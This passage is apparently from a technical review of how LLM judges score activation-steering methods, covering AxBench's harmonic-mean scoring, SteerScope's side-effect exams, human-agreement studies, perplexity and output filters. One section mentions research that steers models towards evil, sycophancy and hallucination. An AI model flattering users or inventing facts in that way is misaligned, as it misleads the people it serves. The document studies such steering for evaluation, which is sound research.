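| Fluency | Answer only | Whether the language reads naturally | Completeness, relevance, wider coherence and informativeness |

None of the prompts covers whether the answer is correct or helpful. A list of invented museums in Montgomery could score 2 for instruction relevance because it is on the right topic. The three scores together therefore leave out part of an answer's quality, even if the judge follows every prompt perfectly.

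The fluency prompt is also ambiguous about how to score the insertion of a concept, which is what steering is supposed to do. The judge is told to note awkward transitions but disregard coherence, and a concept that appears abruptly could count as a problem with either. In an example from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning to drink responsibly. The answer scored only 1 for fluency, although its grammar was faultless.

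All seven randomly picked examples in the same appendix scored 1 for fluency. They include sensible advice about buying fewer shoes, and song lyrics that misspell the singer's name and make little sense, so this middle score seems to cover both good and damaged writing. The judge may also be strict with text from unmodified models. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports average fluency of only 1.06 to 1.12 under AxBench's scoring for four Llama and Gemma models when they were prompted, with no intervention on their activations.

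### How one point can erase a result

AxBench combines the concept score c, the instruction score i and the fluency score f using their harmonic mean:

total = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The total is zero if any of the three scores is zero. The table compares it with the ordinary average.

| Concept, instruction, fluency | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
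| 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The harmonic mean stops a method from scoring well by just repeating "carrot", since a 2 for the concept can't make up for a 0 for fluency. But it also makes some of the judge's errors affect the total much more than others. If the other two scores are 2, giving fluency a 1 instead of a 2 lowers the total from 2 to 1.5, while giving it a 0 instead of a 1 lowers the total from 1.5 to 0. A lenient judge can make the opposite mistake and give a worthless answer a fairly high total.

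These errors can change rankings. Across four combinations of model and layer, the average total was 0.165 for sparse-autoencoder steering and 0.239 for DiffMean, which computes its vector from a difference in average activations. Suppose that the judge wrongly gave 5% of the sparse autoencoder's answers a 0 instead of a 1 for fluency, and that these answers deserved a 2 on each of the other two scores. Correcting the mistake would add 0.075 to the sparse autoencoder's average and close the gap. Closing the gap to prompting, which averaged 0.894, would require the same mistake on almost half of the answers.

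A judge's mistake about the concept can also reduce the total score to 0. In another example from Jørgensen and Hansen, steering towards ornithology turned a history of Walt Disney into the life story of a bird whose parents were thrushes. The judge gave it 0 for the concept and 1 for each of the other scores, so the total was 0. A 2 for the concept would have made the total 1.2.

They also list four failures in which the judge gave a concept score of 0 to text that was close to the concept or full of it. In one, the concept was training and the text was a drawing of a house made from the word "hypertrophy". In three of the four cases, another score was also 0, so correcting the concept score alone wouldn't have changed the total. The errors would still distort the average concept score, which researchers often report separately.

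The total also depends on the order of the calculation. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three scores for each answer, then averages the results. The totals that Jafari and colleagues report match the reverse order, in which each score is averaged across answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer scores 2, 2 and 0, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method gives a total of 0, because neither answer is both fluent and about the concept. Averaging first gives scores of 1, 2 and 1, and a total of 1.2. With the same ratings, averaging first can never give a lower total than AxBench's method, so totals from the two papers aren't comparable.

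### Five people and 30 answers each

The human check on these judges was small. Yang and colleagues report that five people each scored 30 steered answers from six methods applied to one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was 0.57 between people and 0.58 between the judge and people.

The judge therefore agreed with a person about as well as another person did. This is useful evidence, partly because the answers came from steered models. But the people didn't agree with each other very closely, which limits how well the judge's scores could correlate with theirs. If each person's score is a shared opinion plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.57 between people implies that one person's scores correlate with the shared opinion at about 0.75 (the square root of 0.57). The judge's scores would correlate with it at about 0.77 (0.58 divided by 0.75). Under this assumption, GPT-4o-mini is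 roughly as good as one ordinary rater, and averaging several people's scores would be better than using either.

The figures are also imprecise. For two raters and 30 texts, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.78. Using five people narrows the interval, but if they all read the same answers, it narrows less than it normally would with five times as much data.

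A correlation also can't show whether the judge is stricter with one method than with another. If the 30 answers were spread evenly across methods, each method had only five. If the gap between the judge's score and a person's had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across answers, the average gap for one method would have a standard error of 0.27, so the check could easily miss a bias of 0.3 points against that method. Pooling the methods could also hide such a bias, because a judge can get a decent correlation just by distinguishing methods that ruin the text from methods that don't.

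The check is enough to support broad conclusions, such as that prompting did far better than the original sparse autoencoders on these three scores, but not fine rankings. For example, HyperSteer, a method in which a second network generates the steering vector from a description of the concept, averages 0.917 on the *AxBench* leaderboard, and prompting averages 0.894. But HyperSteer's average covers only two of the four combinations of model and layer. Prompting averages 0.903 on those two, so the gap on the same combinations is 0.014 points on a scale of 0 to 2.

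Jørgensen and Hansen ran another trial with Danish undergraduates, whose ratings tended to be higher than GPT-4o-mini's on some scores. They found no clear evidence that the judge favoured particular methods, but they warn that the sample was small. Later studies have compared other judges with human raters on steered text in more detail.

### Choosing the strength with the same judge

Researchers usually test a steering method at several strengths and report the best result. AxBench selects the strength with the highest total judge score. Reporting the score from the same answers used to select the strength would give too high a result, because the top-scoring strength tends to have benefited from chance.

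Suppose ten steering strengths are equally good, and each one's average score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten averages will be about 0.15 above the true value on average, because the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

AxBench could have had a much larger error of this kind, because it chooses a strength separately for each concept from very few answers. If totals for individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.7, an average over five answers has a standard error of 0.31. The best of 14 equally good strengths would then score about 0.53 too high. Averaging over 500 concepts wouldn't remove this error, because choosing the best strength raises the score for every concept.

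*AxBench* avoids this by splitting the ten instructions for each concept in half. It chooses the strength using five instructions and reports the score from the other five. Luck that raised a strength's score on the first five doesn't carry over to the second five, so the reported score is a fair estimate for the chosen strength. But a choice based on five noisy scores often misses the best strength, so a method could do better with a more careful search.

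Splitting the instructions can't remove a systematic error in the judge. Suppose that at one high strength, 20% of the answers are loops that deserve 0 for fluency, but the judge gives them 1, along with 2 for the concept and 1 for instruction relevance. Each of these answers then gets an overall score of 1.2 instead of 0, which adds 0.24 to the average. Because the error is the same on both halves of the instructions, it makes this strength more likely to be selected on one half and then inflates its reported score on the other. This is a small-scale version of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues studied in reward models.

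It could also bias the comparison with prompting in favor of steering. A steering method has 14 chances of landing on a setting that the judge overrates, while a prompt has only one because it has no strength to adjust.

Yang and colleagues instead picked one strength per method for all concepts, using the same instructions as in their reported results, and they acknowledge that this may make the results slightly optimistic. With ten answers for each of 500 concepts, a standard deviation of 0.7 gives a standard error of about 0.01, so even picking the highest-scoring of 14 equally good strengths should inflate the score by less than 0.02.

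### SteerScope adds exams

In SteerScope (October 2026), Yang and colleagues tested 23 steering methods. They kept AxBench's three judge scores, citing its human check as support, but added tests that don't depend on GPT-4o-mini. They used the concept score to measure whether steering worked, and eleven other measures to track side effects. GPT-4o-mini scores only two of the eleven, fluency and instruction relevance. Seven others have fixed scoring rules, including exams in knowledge, mathematics and language understanding, a test of truthfulness and two measures of social bias. For the last two, a Llama model judges how often the steered model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

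The overall side effect is the average loss across these measures, each divided by the length of its scale:

side effect = (1/11) × sum of (loss on each measure ÷ range of that measure)

A side effect of 0.10 means that the measures got worse by an average of 10% of their ranges, compared with the unsteered model.

On this test, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. A-PSR, which learns a steering direction for each layer and adjusts the strength from token to token, arguably came closest. The next table shows changes in the judge's scores for Gemma-2-9B on 50 concepts, with each method at its chosen strength. For detailed prompting, another language model writes a prompt for each concept, while simple prompting uses one fixed sentence.

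| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in instruction relevance | Loss in fluency | Gain in AxBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Detailed prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Simple prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench's total score, but its overall side effect of 0.12 is worse than the fluency score suggests. Fluency fell by 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 2, which is 5% of the range, and instruction relevance fell by 10% of its range. For all eleven measures to average 12%, the other nine must have worsened by about 13% on average. This estimate is rough because the overall figure covers more concepts than the table.

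The result doesn't depend much on giving the measures equal weight. When Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, drawn uniformly, prompting remained unbeaten in at least 99.8% of them on both models. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, it remained unbeaten in 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. But changing the weights can't correct errors in the concept score, which comes entirely from GPT-4o-mini. If the judge systematically overlooks concepts in steered text, some steering methods may be better than their scores indicate.

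Yang and colleagues also examined whether the side-effect measures rank the methods in the same order. On Gemma-2-9B, most of the rankings agreed fairly well, but the ranking by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, agreement was mixed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model was already failing many of the harder exam questions, so steering could do less damage to its performance.

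The judged scores and the exams therefore agree only partly, and even good agreement wouldn't show that the judge is accurate. Each method's ranking depends on how strongly it steers at its chosen setting. A method that barely changes the model will do little damage on any measure, and a strong one may do damage on all of them, which alone would make the rankings similar. In most of the exams, the steered model also writes nothing, because the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the available answers. These exams can reveal lost knowledge but not whether a particular paragraph deserved a 1 or a 2 for fluency.

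SteerScope also used the judge on languages that the human check didn't cover. Yang and colleagues gave the steered models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare on Gemma-2-2B, instruction relevance fell more than it did in English, and for 9 of them fluency did too. HyperSteer's fluency loss rose from 0.16 in English to 0.45. The researchers subtracted the unsteered model's score in each language, which removes any general penalty the judge applies to, say, Korean text. It doesn't remove an extra penalty for steered Korean text, and the human check couldn't have detected one because its five raters were rating answers to English instructions. The steered answers may be worse in these languages, but the judge's scores alone can't establish that.

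### Can sparse autoencoders beat the baselines?

The full title of *AxBench* states that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". The result discouraged people who hoped to control models using the features that these networks find. On average, sparse autoencoders scored 0.165, compared with 0.894 for prompting and 0.615 for LoRA, a low-compute form of further training that adds small sets of weights to a model.

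*AxBench* attributed the low scores partly to the feature labels, which a language model had written and some of which were poor. If a feature labelled "baseball" actually makes the model write about stadiums, the judge will check the text for baseball and give a low score, even though the feature's effect is strong and consistent. Choosing features better did raise the scores. On the *AxBench* leaderboard, a 2025 method by Arad and colleagues that keeps only some of the features averages 0.508 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.166 for the original features.

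Jørgensen and Hansen went further in May 2026 by replacing the labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts by topic, and measured how often each feature was active in each post. They then matched features to tags, favoring features that were active in most posts with the tag and in few others. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, as well as features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

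Steering with features from several of the 11 sites scored about the same as AxBench's figure for LoRA, but below prompting. The researchers tuned their method on one layer and seven sites by maximising the judge's concept score, but they also tested it on another layer and four other sites. They couldn't steer a Llama model well with the same approach.

The new labels might have helped the judge as well as the steering. A tag such as "baseball" is easier to recognise than a vague description, and prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that steering had mostly caught up with prompting on the concept score, the only one of the three that uses the label. If the judge had merely understood the labels better, both methods should have benefited. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because scores stop at 2 and a method that already scores high has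 less room to improve.

In a second, more convincing comparison, they restored the old automatic labels of the features their method had selected and compared these features with random ones that also had automatic labels. The selected features still steered better. Both groups had the same judge and type of label, so most of the difference probably came from the features, although the selected ones may also have had clearer labels.

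The claim to match LoRA is weaker because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts and might have risen with simpler labels, as prompting's did. Jørgensen and Hansen also searched for the best strength more thoroughly. AxBench chose a strength for each concept, not one for all features as they describe. But they tried 20 strengths and had 20 instructions for each feature, repeatedly using 15 to choose the strength and 5 to measure the score, whereas AxBench had only 5 for each purpose. A more reliable choice of strength should raise the score without any change in the features.

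Both sides used GPT-4o-mini and the same three scores, so the dispute is mainly about features, labels and the search for a strength. The judge may still have made sparse autoencoders look worse than they are. A prompted model receives the label and can write about it directly, while a steered model writes about whatever the feature represents. A judge that reads labels narrowly will therefore penalise steering more often, as it may have done with the bird version of Walt Disney. A low score is fair if it is meant to measure whether researchers can get the topic they asked for, but misleading if it is meant to measure whether the feature controls the text at all.

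Both sides also rely on the same judge, so both lack evidence on lost knowledge and reasoning, which AxBench's scores don't measure. Jørgensen and Hansen still call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than prompting. SteerScope does measure lost knowledge and reasoning, and sparse autoencoders did badly there too, but Yang and colleagues tested features chosen with AxBench's original methods. Testing the features selected with Stack Exchange tags on SteerScope would show whether they do more or less damage.

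## Two studies comparing judges with people on steered text

AxBench's human check was too small to show whether the judge treats all steering methods alike. Two studies from 2026 collected many more human ratings, using rubrics adapted from AxBench. In June, Macocco and colleagues reported that people and a judge agreed fairly well on single texts, except on whether the text followed its instruction. In October, Xenos and colleagues found that people and a judge ranked steering methods in the same order but agreed poorly on the fluency of single texts.

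### Ratings of 1,200 continuations

Macocco and colleagues gave eight models short prompts such as "Tell a secret" and tried to make them write about each of 60 concepts, such as carrots, chairs and golf. They compared three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. Four of the models were base models, which only continue text, and four had been further trained to follow instructions. The judge was OLMo2-32B, an open model.

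To check the judge, the six researchers divided 1,200 randomly chosen continuations among themselves. They scored each one from 0 to 2 using the judge's instructions, without knowing which model or method had produced it. They also scored 200 texts from an experiment on removing toxicity, which the table calls concept removal.

| Score | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart | Linear kappa |
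|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept injection | 992 (84%) | 141 | 55 | 0.779 |
| Fluency | 1,004 (85%) | 169 | 15 | 0.620 |
| Instruction following | 817 (69%) | 326 | 45 | 0.456 |
| Concept removal | 172 (86%) | 28 | 0 | 0.856 |

The first three rows each add up to 1,188, and the paper doesn't explain the missing 12.

Fluency had slightly more exact matches than concept injection and far fewer two-point gaps. Its kappa was still lower, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and fluency scores were more bunched together, so two raters could match more often by chance. Based on the figures, randomly paired fluency scores would differ by 0.44 points on average, compared with 0.96 for concept injection.

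There were only 15 two-point gaps, which is reassuring. A judge that couldn't recognise loops would often give a 2 to text that people gave a 0, but this judge did so at most 15 times.

The judge and the person agreed least on the score for following instructions. In 176 cases the judge gave a 2 and the person gave a 1, mostly for text that only commented on the instruction or specified it further. For example, when the prompt was "Explain a belief", one continuation defined the word "belief" instead of explaining a particular belief. Counting all 176 as matches would raise exact agreement from 69% to 84%, in line with the other scores. But the rubric already assigned a 1 to such text, so these cases look like real errors by the judge.

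This leniency could distort a comparison of methods. Suppose an unsteered model answers with a definition, and steering replaces it with something unrelated to the prompt. People's scores would drop from 1 to 0 and the judge's from 2 to 0, so the damage would look twice as large in the judge's scores.

The researchers also scored 30 shared texts, and their kappa averaged 0.82 across all pairs of raters and all measures. The judge's average over the first three rows of the table is 0.62, so its scores seem to have matched a person's less closely than the researchers' scores matched each other's. Colleagues who design a study together may share an unusually precise idea of what its scores mean, though, so outside raters might have agreed less.

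The choice of prompt may have made the judge's kappas slightly too high. AxBench has its judge explain a score before giving it. Macocco and colleagues asked for the score first, partly because the scores then agreed better with their own ratings and partly because it cut the judge's output from about 150 tokens to 10. Picking the better of two prompts on the same ratings used to report agreement biases that agreement upward, but with only two options and over a thousand texts the effect should be small.

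A bigger limitation is that the table pools steered text with everything else. Steering hardly changed the instruction-tuned models, so the damaged text came mainly from steered base models. If the random sample drew equally from every combination of model and method, only about 25% to 30% of it, or roughly 300 texts, came from steered base models. People and the judge gave different fluency scores to 184 texts. Agreement on the steered base models could therefore range from under 40%, if all 184 were among those 300, to 100%, if none were. Both extremes are unlikely, but the pooled figure can't narrow the range. Agreement might be better than average on heavily steered text, since text that repeats in a loop is easy to score.

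### Why perplexity misses repetition

The same study compared the judge's scores with cheaper measures. Perplexity did badly as a measure of fluency, and the way it is calculated explains why. A language model assigns a probability p to each word of a text, given the words before it, and

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Suppose a sentence has ten different words, each with a probability of 0.05. Its perplexity is 20. If a steered model writes the sentence ten times in a row, the words are easy to predict after the first time. If each repeated word has a probability of 0.95, the perplexity of the whole text is only 1.4. Lower perplexity is supposed to mean better text, so the repeated text appears far better than the single sentence.

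The type-token ratio (different words divided by total words) falls from 1 to 0.1 in this example, which correctly indicates a problem.

Macocco and colleagues give real examples. The perplexities below are theirs, and the ratios come from counting the words in each full text.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", five times | 4.29 | 0.20 |
| "The main part of the plant is the root…" | 5.15 | 0.58 |
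| "Once, in a land of eternal twilight, a young rabbit…" | 17.47 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

The repetitive text has the lowest perplexity of the four. The question has perfect grammar but the highest perplexity, because "carrot" is surprising after "the sound of the" and there are few other words to bring the average down. Text from fine-tuned models often had high perplexity for a similar reason, as its vivid descriptions used unusual words. Perplexity can therefore be low for repetitive text and high for well-written text.

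The type-token ratio tracked the judge's fluency scores well because most of the damage in this study was repetition. The ratio ignores word order, so a random list of different words gets a perfect 1. It also falls as texts get longer, because words like "the" repeat. The researchers limited this effect by stopping each continuation at 100 tokens. They warn that the ratio may not be sensitive enough for future steering methods that do subtler damage.

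### Three screens for each response

Xenos and colleagues recruited 23 raters to test a judge based on Qwen2.5-32B. The raters scored 296 responses from five conditions: the researchers' own steering method, three existing methods and no steering. Ten concepts with six instructions each would have given 300 responses across the five conditions, but the judge failed to return scores for four.

Each rater scored 17 or 18 responses in random order, without knowing which method had produced them, and never saw two responses to the same instruction. Every response appeared on three screens in turn:

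1. The first screen showed only the response, and the rater scored its fluency.
2. The second added the user's instruction, and the rater scored how closely the response related to it.
3. The third showed the response with the concept, and the rater scored how fully the concept was present.

Raters couldn't change earlier scores, so they couldn't mark down a response's fluency after discovering that it was off topic. This also nearly matched the judge's setup, since the judge scores each quality in a separate call. The main difference was that people had already read the instruction when they scored the concept, while the judge scored it without the instruction.

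Before starting, each rater had to score two test responses correctly. One repeated the same sentence three times and had to get a 0 for fluency. The other was an ordinary answer to a translation request and had to get a 0 for a concept about product development. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either test, a rule they had preregistered. The remaining raters knew how to score an obvious loop, so the study mainly tests agreement on less obvious cases.

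People and the judge ranked the five conditions in the same order on AxBench's combined score, but their scores for individual responses matched less well. The rank correlation was 0.548 for both the concept and relation to the instruction, and only 0.194 for fluency.

### How much a ceiling can explain

Xenos and colleagues attribute the low fluency correlation to the judge being stricter than people. People gave the top score to 228 of the 296 responses (77%), while the judge gave a 1 to 175 of them. Because most human scores were identical, they had little variation for the judge's scores to correlate with.

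If people and the judge had agreed perfectly about which responses were more fluent and differed only in their cutoffs between 0, 1 and 2, the rank correlation would have been between about 0.45 and 0.55, given the counts above and the average gap of 0.33 points. The ceiling and the judge's strictness can therefore explain why the correlation was far below 1, but not why it was as low as 0.194.

Noise in the human scores could account for much of the rest. Of the 296 responses, 202 had one rater and 94 had two or more. On those 94, raters gave the same fluency score 71% of the time. If raters scored at random but gave 77% of responses a score of 2, two of them would still match about 62% to 65% of the time. An ordinary kappa would therefore be about 0.2, assuming the 94 responses were typical.

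The paper instead reports a different agreement statistic, Gwet's AC2, which was 0.78 for fluency. The researchers chose it because kappa has a recognised problem: it can be very low when nearly all scores fall in one category, even if raters usually match. However, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing Gwet's coefficients with kappa values or interpreting them on the same scale. The 0.78 therefore doesn't show that these raters agreed better than the judge and raters in the June study, whose kappa for fluency was 0.62.

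A ceiling effect and noisy human scores could produce a correlation of 0.194 even if the judge ordered the responses well. But the judge's strictness did limit exact agreement. It gave a 2 to at most 121 responses, so it could have matched people's fluency scores on at most about 64% of responses, compared with 71% between two people and 85% in the June study.

The two studies used judges of the same size and similar wording for the scores, so the instructions may explain part of this difference. Macocco and colleagues gave people and the judge the same instructions. Xenos and colleagues told only the people to ignore headings and lists, so their judge may have been stricter partly because it lacked this rule.

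Some of the judge's strictness also looks arbitrary. In one published set of examples, two methods produced answers to a maths question with nearly identical openings and the same layout, and both stopped at the length limit. The judge gave one a 2 for fluency and the other a 1.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in stages. It avoided a pile-up of top fluency scores by picking 100 texts spread evenly across its judge's five fluency levels. Two of the researchers then marked whether they agreed with each of the judge's scores. Agreement was 73% for fluency, compared with 99% for sentiment and 97% for topic. Fluency was still the hardest to score, though it had more possible scores. The 73% may be too high, because people who see a score may be inclined to accept it.

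### Strictness that varies by method

A strict judge distorts comparisons if it is stricter with some methods than with others, a form of differential judge error. For example, if the judge marks down headings and lists, and a steering method happens to remove them, the judge will underestimate how much that method damages fluency.

A judge can apply the same standard to every response and still rank them wrongly, because being stricter or more lenient than people affects some texts more than others. For example, suppose people give slightly awkward text a 2 but the judge gives it a 1.

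| Method | Perfect | Slightly awkward | Clearly flawed | People's average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| B | 80% | 0% | 20% | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Both people and the judge give clearly flawed text a 1. People rank method A above method B, and the judge ranks B above A, although it isn't biased against either method. So even if Xenos and colleagues are right that the judge is only stricter than people, its fluency rankings could still be wrong.

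To tell whether the judge's strictness distorts comparisons, researchers would need the average fluency scores from people and from the judge for each of the five conditions. If the judge scored about 0.33 points lower than people in every condition, its strictness would have little effect on comparisons between them. If the gap were 0.1 for unsteered text and 0.5 for one steering method, most of that method's apparent loss of fluency might come from the judge. Researchers could then look for the cause by asking people to rate the same responses on a finer scale that separates perfect text from slightly awkward text.

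The published tables don't give these averages. They show each condition's combined score from people and from the judge, but break down fluency by method only for people. People rated the researchers' own method less fluent than no steering on 33% of instructions, and less fluent than another steering method on 21% to 26%. The researchers plan to release their data after the paper is accepted.

Each condition has about 59 responses. If the gap between a person's score and the judge's has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference in average gap between two conditions would have a margin of error of about 0.25 points. The study should therefore be able to detect a difference of 0.4 points, but probably not one of 0.1.

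### Concepts that are hard to score

For some concepts, it is impossible to tell successful steering from damage to the model. AxBench's concepts include punctuation marks, prepositions and the word "what". A response full of stray commas could be the result of successful steering towards punctuation or of the model breaking down. Xenos and colleagues left out such concepts for this reason, and also left out code and mathematics so that ordinary readers could follow the responses.

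These exclusions make the human ratings easier to interpret, but the study's main results use all 50 concepts. The ten in the human study came from a pool of 35, so at least 15 of the 50 could not have been chosen for it. A better judge wouldn't solve the problem with punctuation concepts, because the concept and fluency scores reward opposite things. Reporting those concepts separately would at least keep them out of the average for the others.

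Macocco and colleagues largely avoided the problem by choosing concepts such as animals, vegetables, furniture and sports. These were also easier to recognise, which may explain why their judge did better at detecting them, giving the same concept score as a person 84% of the time. In the October study, even two people agreed on the concept only 55% of the time. Its concepts included "references to temporal states and experiences related to aging", and it's hard to say whether a passing mention of a birthday should count. When a concept is described this vaguely, low agreement between a judge and a person may be due more to the description than to the judge.

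### Ranking methods and scoring single texts

A judge can be unreliable on single texts and still rank methods well, because random errors cancel out in an average. If a judge's score for one response is typically off by 0.7 points in a random direction, its average over 59 responses is typically off by only 0.09.

The measures in the June study that need little compute show the same effect. Macocco and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar each text was in meaning to the name of the concept. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the average similarity had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the judge's average concept score. The relationship was weaker for single texts. Similarity averaged 0.39 (standard deviation 0.15) for texts the judge scored 2 and 0.20 (standard deviation 0.13) for texts it scored 1. If both groups are normally distributed, a random text with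 a score of 1 would have a higher similarity than a random text with a score of 2 about one time in six.

But errors that consistently favour one method don't cancel out. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges score 4,000 comparisons between nine unmodified chatbots. A user had voted on each comparison. The table shows how well each judge matched individual votes, and how many of the 36 pairs of chatbots it ranked differently from the users.

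| Judge | Kappa with individual votes | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 |

All five kappas are low, partly because a single user's vote is noisy. Two judges still produced almost the same ranking as the users, but GPT-6 Luna's ranking was not much better than a random order, which would differ from the users' on about 18 pairs. Han and Kim had predicted that the judges' rankings would match the users' despite the low kappas, and concluded that they didn't. A judge that correlates poorly with people on single texts may therefore still produce a good ranking, but the low correlation gives no reason to expect one.

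A matching ranking can also be weak evidence about a judge. Han and Kim found that, for every judge, including GPT-6 Luna, purely random errors could have produced a ranking as close to the users' as the one they observed. They couldn't tell from a ranking of nine systems alone whether a judge's errors were random or systematic, and Xenos and colleagues had only five systems. Tests on single responses, however, can miss a bias towards particular systems because they usually ignore which system wrote each response, as Gera, Boni and colleagues argue in *JuStRank* (2024).

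Judges and people also agree on rankings more easily when the systems are very different. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that a judge of search engines may separate good systems from bad ones but fail to separate the best few. The October study included unsteered text, which rarely mentions the concept, so its combined score is close to zero. The researchers' own method averaged 1.01 from both people and the judge. The next-best method averaged 0.50 in one set of ratings and 0.66 in the other, so the two sets gave the same order but different gaps between the top two methods.

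The match on the combined score is also weak evidence that the judge scores fluency accurately. Suppose one method expresses the concept perfectly in 60% of its responses, another does so in 20%, and neither expresses it at all in the rest. If every response deserves a 2 on the other two scores, the combined scores should be 1.2 and 0.4. If the judge wrongly takes a full point off the first method's fluency, its combined score falls only to 0.9, and the order stays the same. The identical averages of 1.01 could also result from errors that offset each other. People gave higher fluency scores overall than the judge did, so the judge may have been more generous than people to the top method on another score.

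*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) relies on the same kind of evidence, from a smaller human study. Ten trained annotators rated how two steering methods and an unsteered model responded to 50 prompts. The paper cites similar trends in the human and automatic scores as support for its judge. But three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match the human one a sixth of the time.

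The October results therefore support using that judge to decide which of several very different methods expresses a concept best overall. They don't support using it to rank methods by fluency or to decide whether a single response is fluent enough to keep. A filter that kept only responses the judge scored 2 would have discarded at least 107 of the 228 that people considered almost perfect. The June results are better for single texts, but researchers would need separate figures for steered text before relying on them for that purpose.

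## Judges that filter, label and compare steered outputs

Researchers also use judges to remove incoherent steered outputs before calculating a success rate, to sort outputs into successes and failures, or to pick which of two outputs shows a behaviour more clearly. Errors in these judgments change the percentage that a paper reports, and sometimes the text that a steering method learns from.

### A coherence score that ignores correctness

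*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) steered models towards character traits, including evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and hallucination (making things up). An LLM judge scored each answer's coherence from 0 to 100. Heyman and Vandeputte reused this judge in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) and reprinted its prompt. An answer scores 0 if it "makes absolutely no sense" and isn't valid English, and 50 if it rambles and seems a bit confused. A score of 100 requires a clear understanding of the question and no hallucinations or other signs of confusion. The judge must ignore whether the answer is correct or logical, so a completely wrong answer can still score 100, and the prompt gives the example of something a mean person might say.

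Telling the judge to ignore correctness makes sense in a study of character. A sycophantic model will endorse a user's false belief, and a judge that penalized this would record successful steering as damage. The prompt is less clear about hallucination. The instruction to ignore correctness allows a fluent, invented biography to score 100, but the description of the top score rules this out. If the judge follows the description, it will treat hallucination as a loss of coherence, and hallucination will look harder to steer than the other traits.

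The score also can't detect lost knowledge, a case of construct underrepresentation. The test questions make such losses even harder to see. One asks whether the model agrees that traditional holidays have become too commercialised, and a model could answer that coherently even after losing much of what it knows about history or chemistry.

Some evidence suggests that two methods can produce equally coherent text while one does more damage. Heyman and Vandeputte developed A-PSR, the method that came closest to prompting in SteerScope. When they adjusted its strength to match the coherence of prompting, it expressed the traits slightly more strongly on two models and much more strongly on a third (83.9 against 71.6 out of 100). But in SteerScope, which includes exams, A-PSR had more side effects than prompting. The two studies used different models and targets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

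The wording of the judge's prompt can also cause errors. For an experiment that included steering models to answer in other languages, Heyman and Vandeputte changed "not even valid English" in that prompt to "not even using a valid language". With the original wording, a perfect answer in Hindi could have scored 0. The same judge's average coherence scores for four unedited models fell by 2 to 9 points when the researchers added formatting instructions to the models' prompts, such as to avoid commas. The answers may have been worse, or the judge may have penalized odd formatting as if it were incoherence. Heyman and Vandeputte mention no human check of the coherence scores in describing their experiments, so it is hard to tell which.

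### What a filter does to a reported rate

Dropping incoherent outputs changes what a success rate measures. In this invented example, two steering methods each produce 100 outputs, and the judge makes no mistakes.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs dropped as incoherent | 40 | 5 |
| Outputs kept | 60 | 95 |
| Kept outputs that show the trait | 45 | 57 |
| Rate among kept outputs | 75% | 60% |
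| Rate among all outputs | 45% | 57% |

Method A looks better if the paper reports only the filtered rate, although method B produces more outputs that are both coherent and in character. The filtered rate can still be useful for checking whether a vector represents the trait at all, but a developer who wants to use the method needs the rate among all outputs. If the paper also reports the share of outputs kept, readers can calculate either rate from the other (for example, 60% of 75% is 45%).

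However, the rate among all outputs is more sensitive to the judge's errors than the filtered rate, which can look stable even when the filter is unreliable. Suppose the judge wrongly keeps 10 of method A's incoherent outputs, all of which mention the trait. The filtered rate rises only from 75% to 79%, but the rate among all outputs rises from 45% to 55%. If the judge instead wrongly drops 10 coherent outputs that mention the trait, the two rates fall to 70% and 35%.

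Heyman and Vandeputte kept all test outputs. For each method, they searched for the steering strength at which average coherence reached a target, then compared how strongly the methods expressed the trait. They used two targets, a coherence score of 80 and the score that prompting achieved, which was evidently higher. The table shows results on Qwen2.5-7B for three ways of computing a vector added at one layer with constant strength.

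| How the vector was computed | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average activations | 74.8 | 34.8 |
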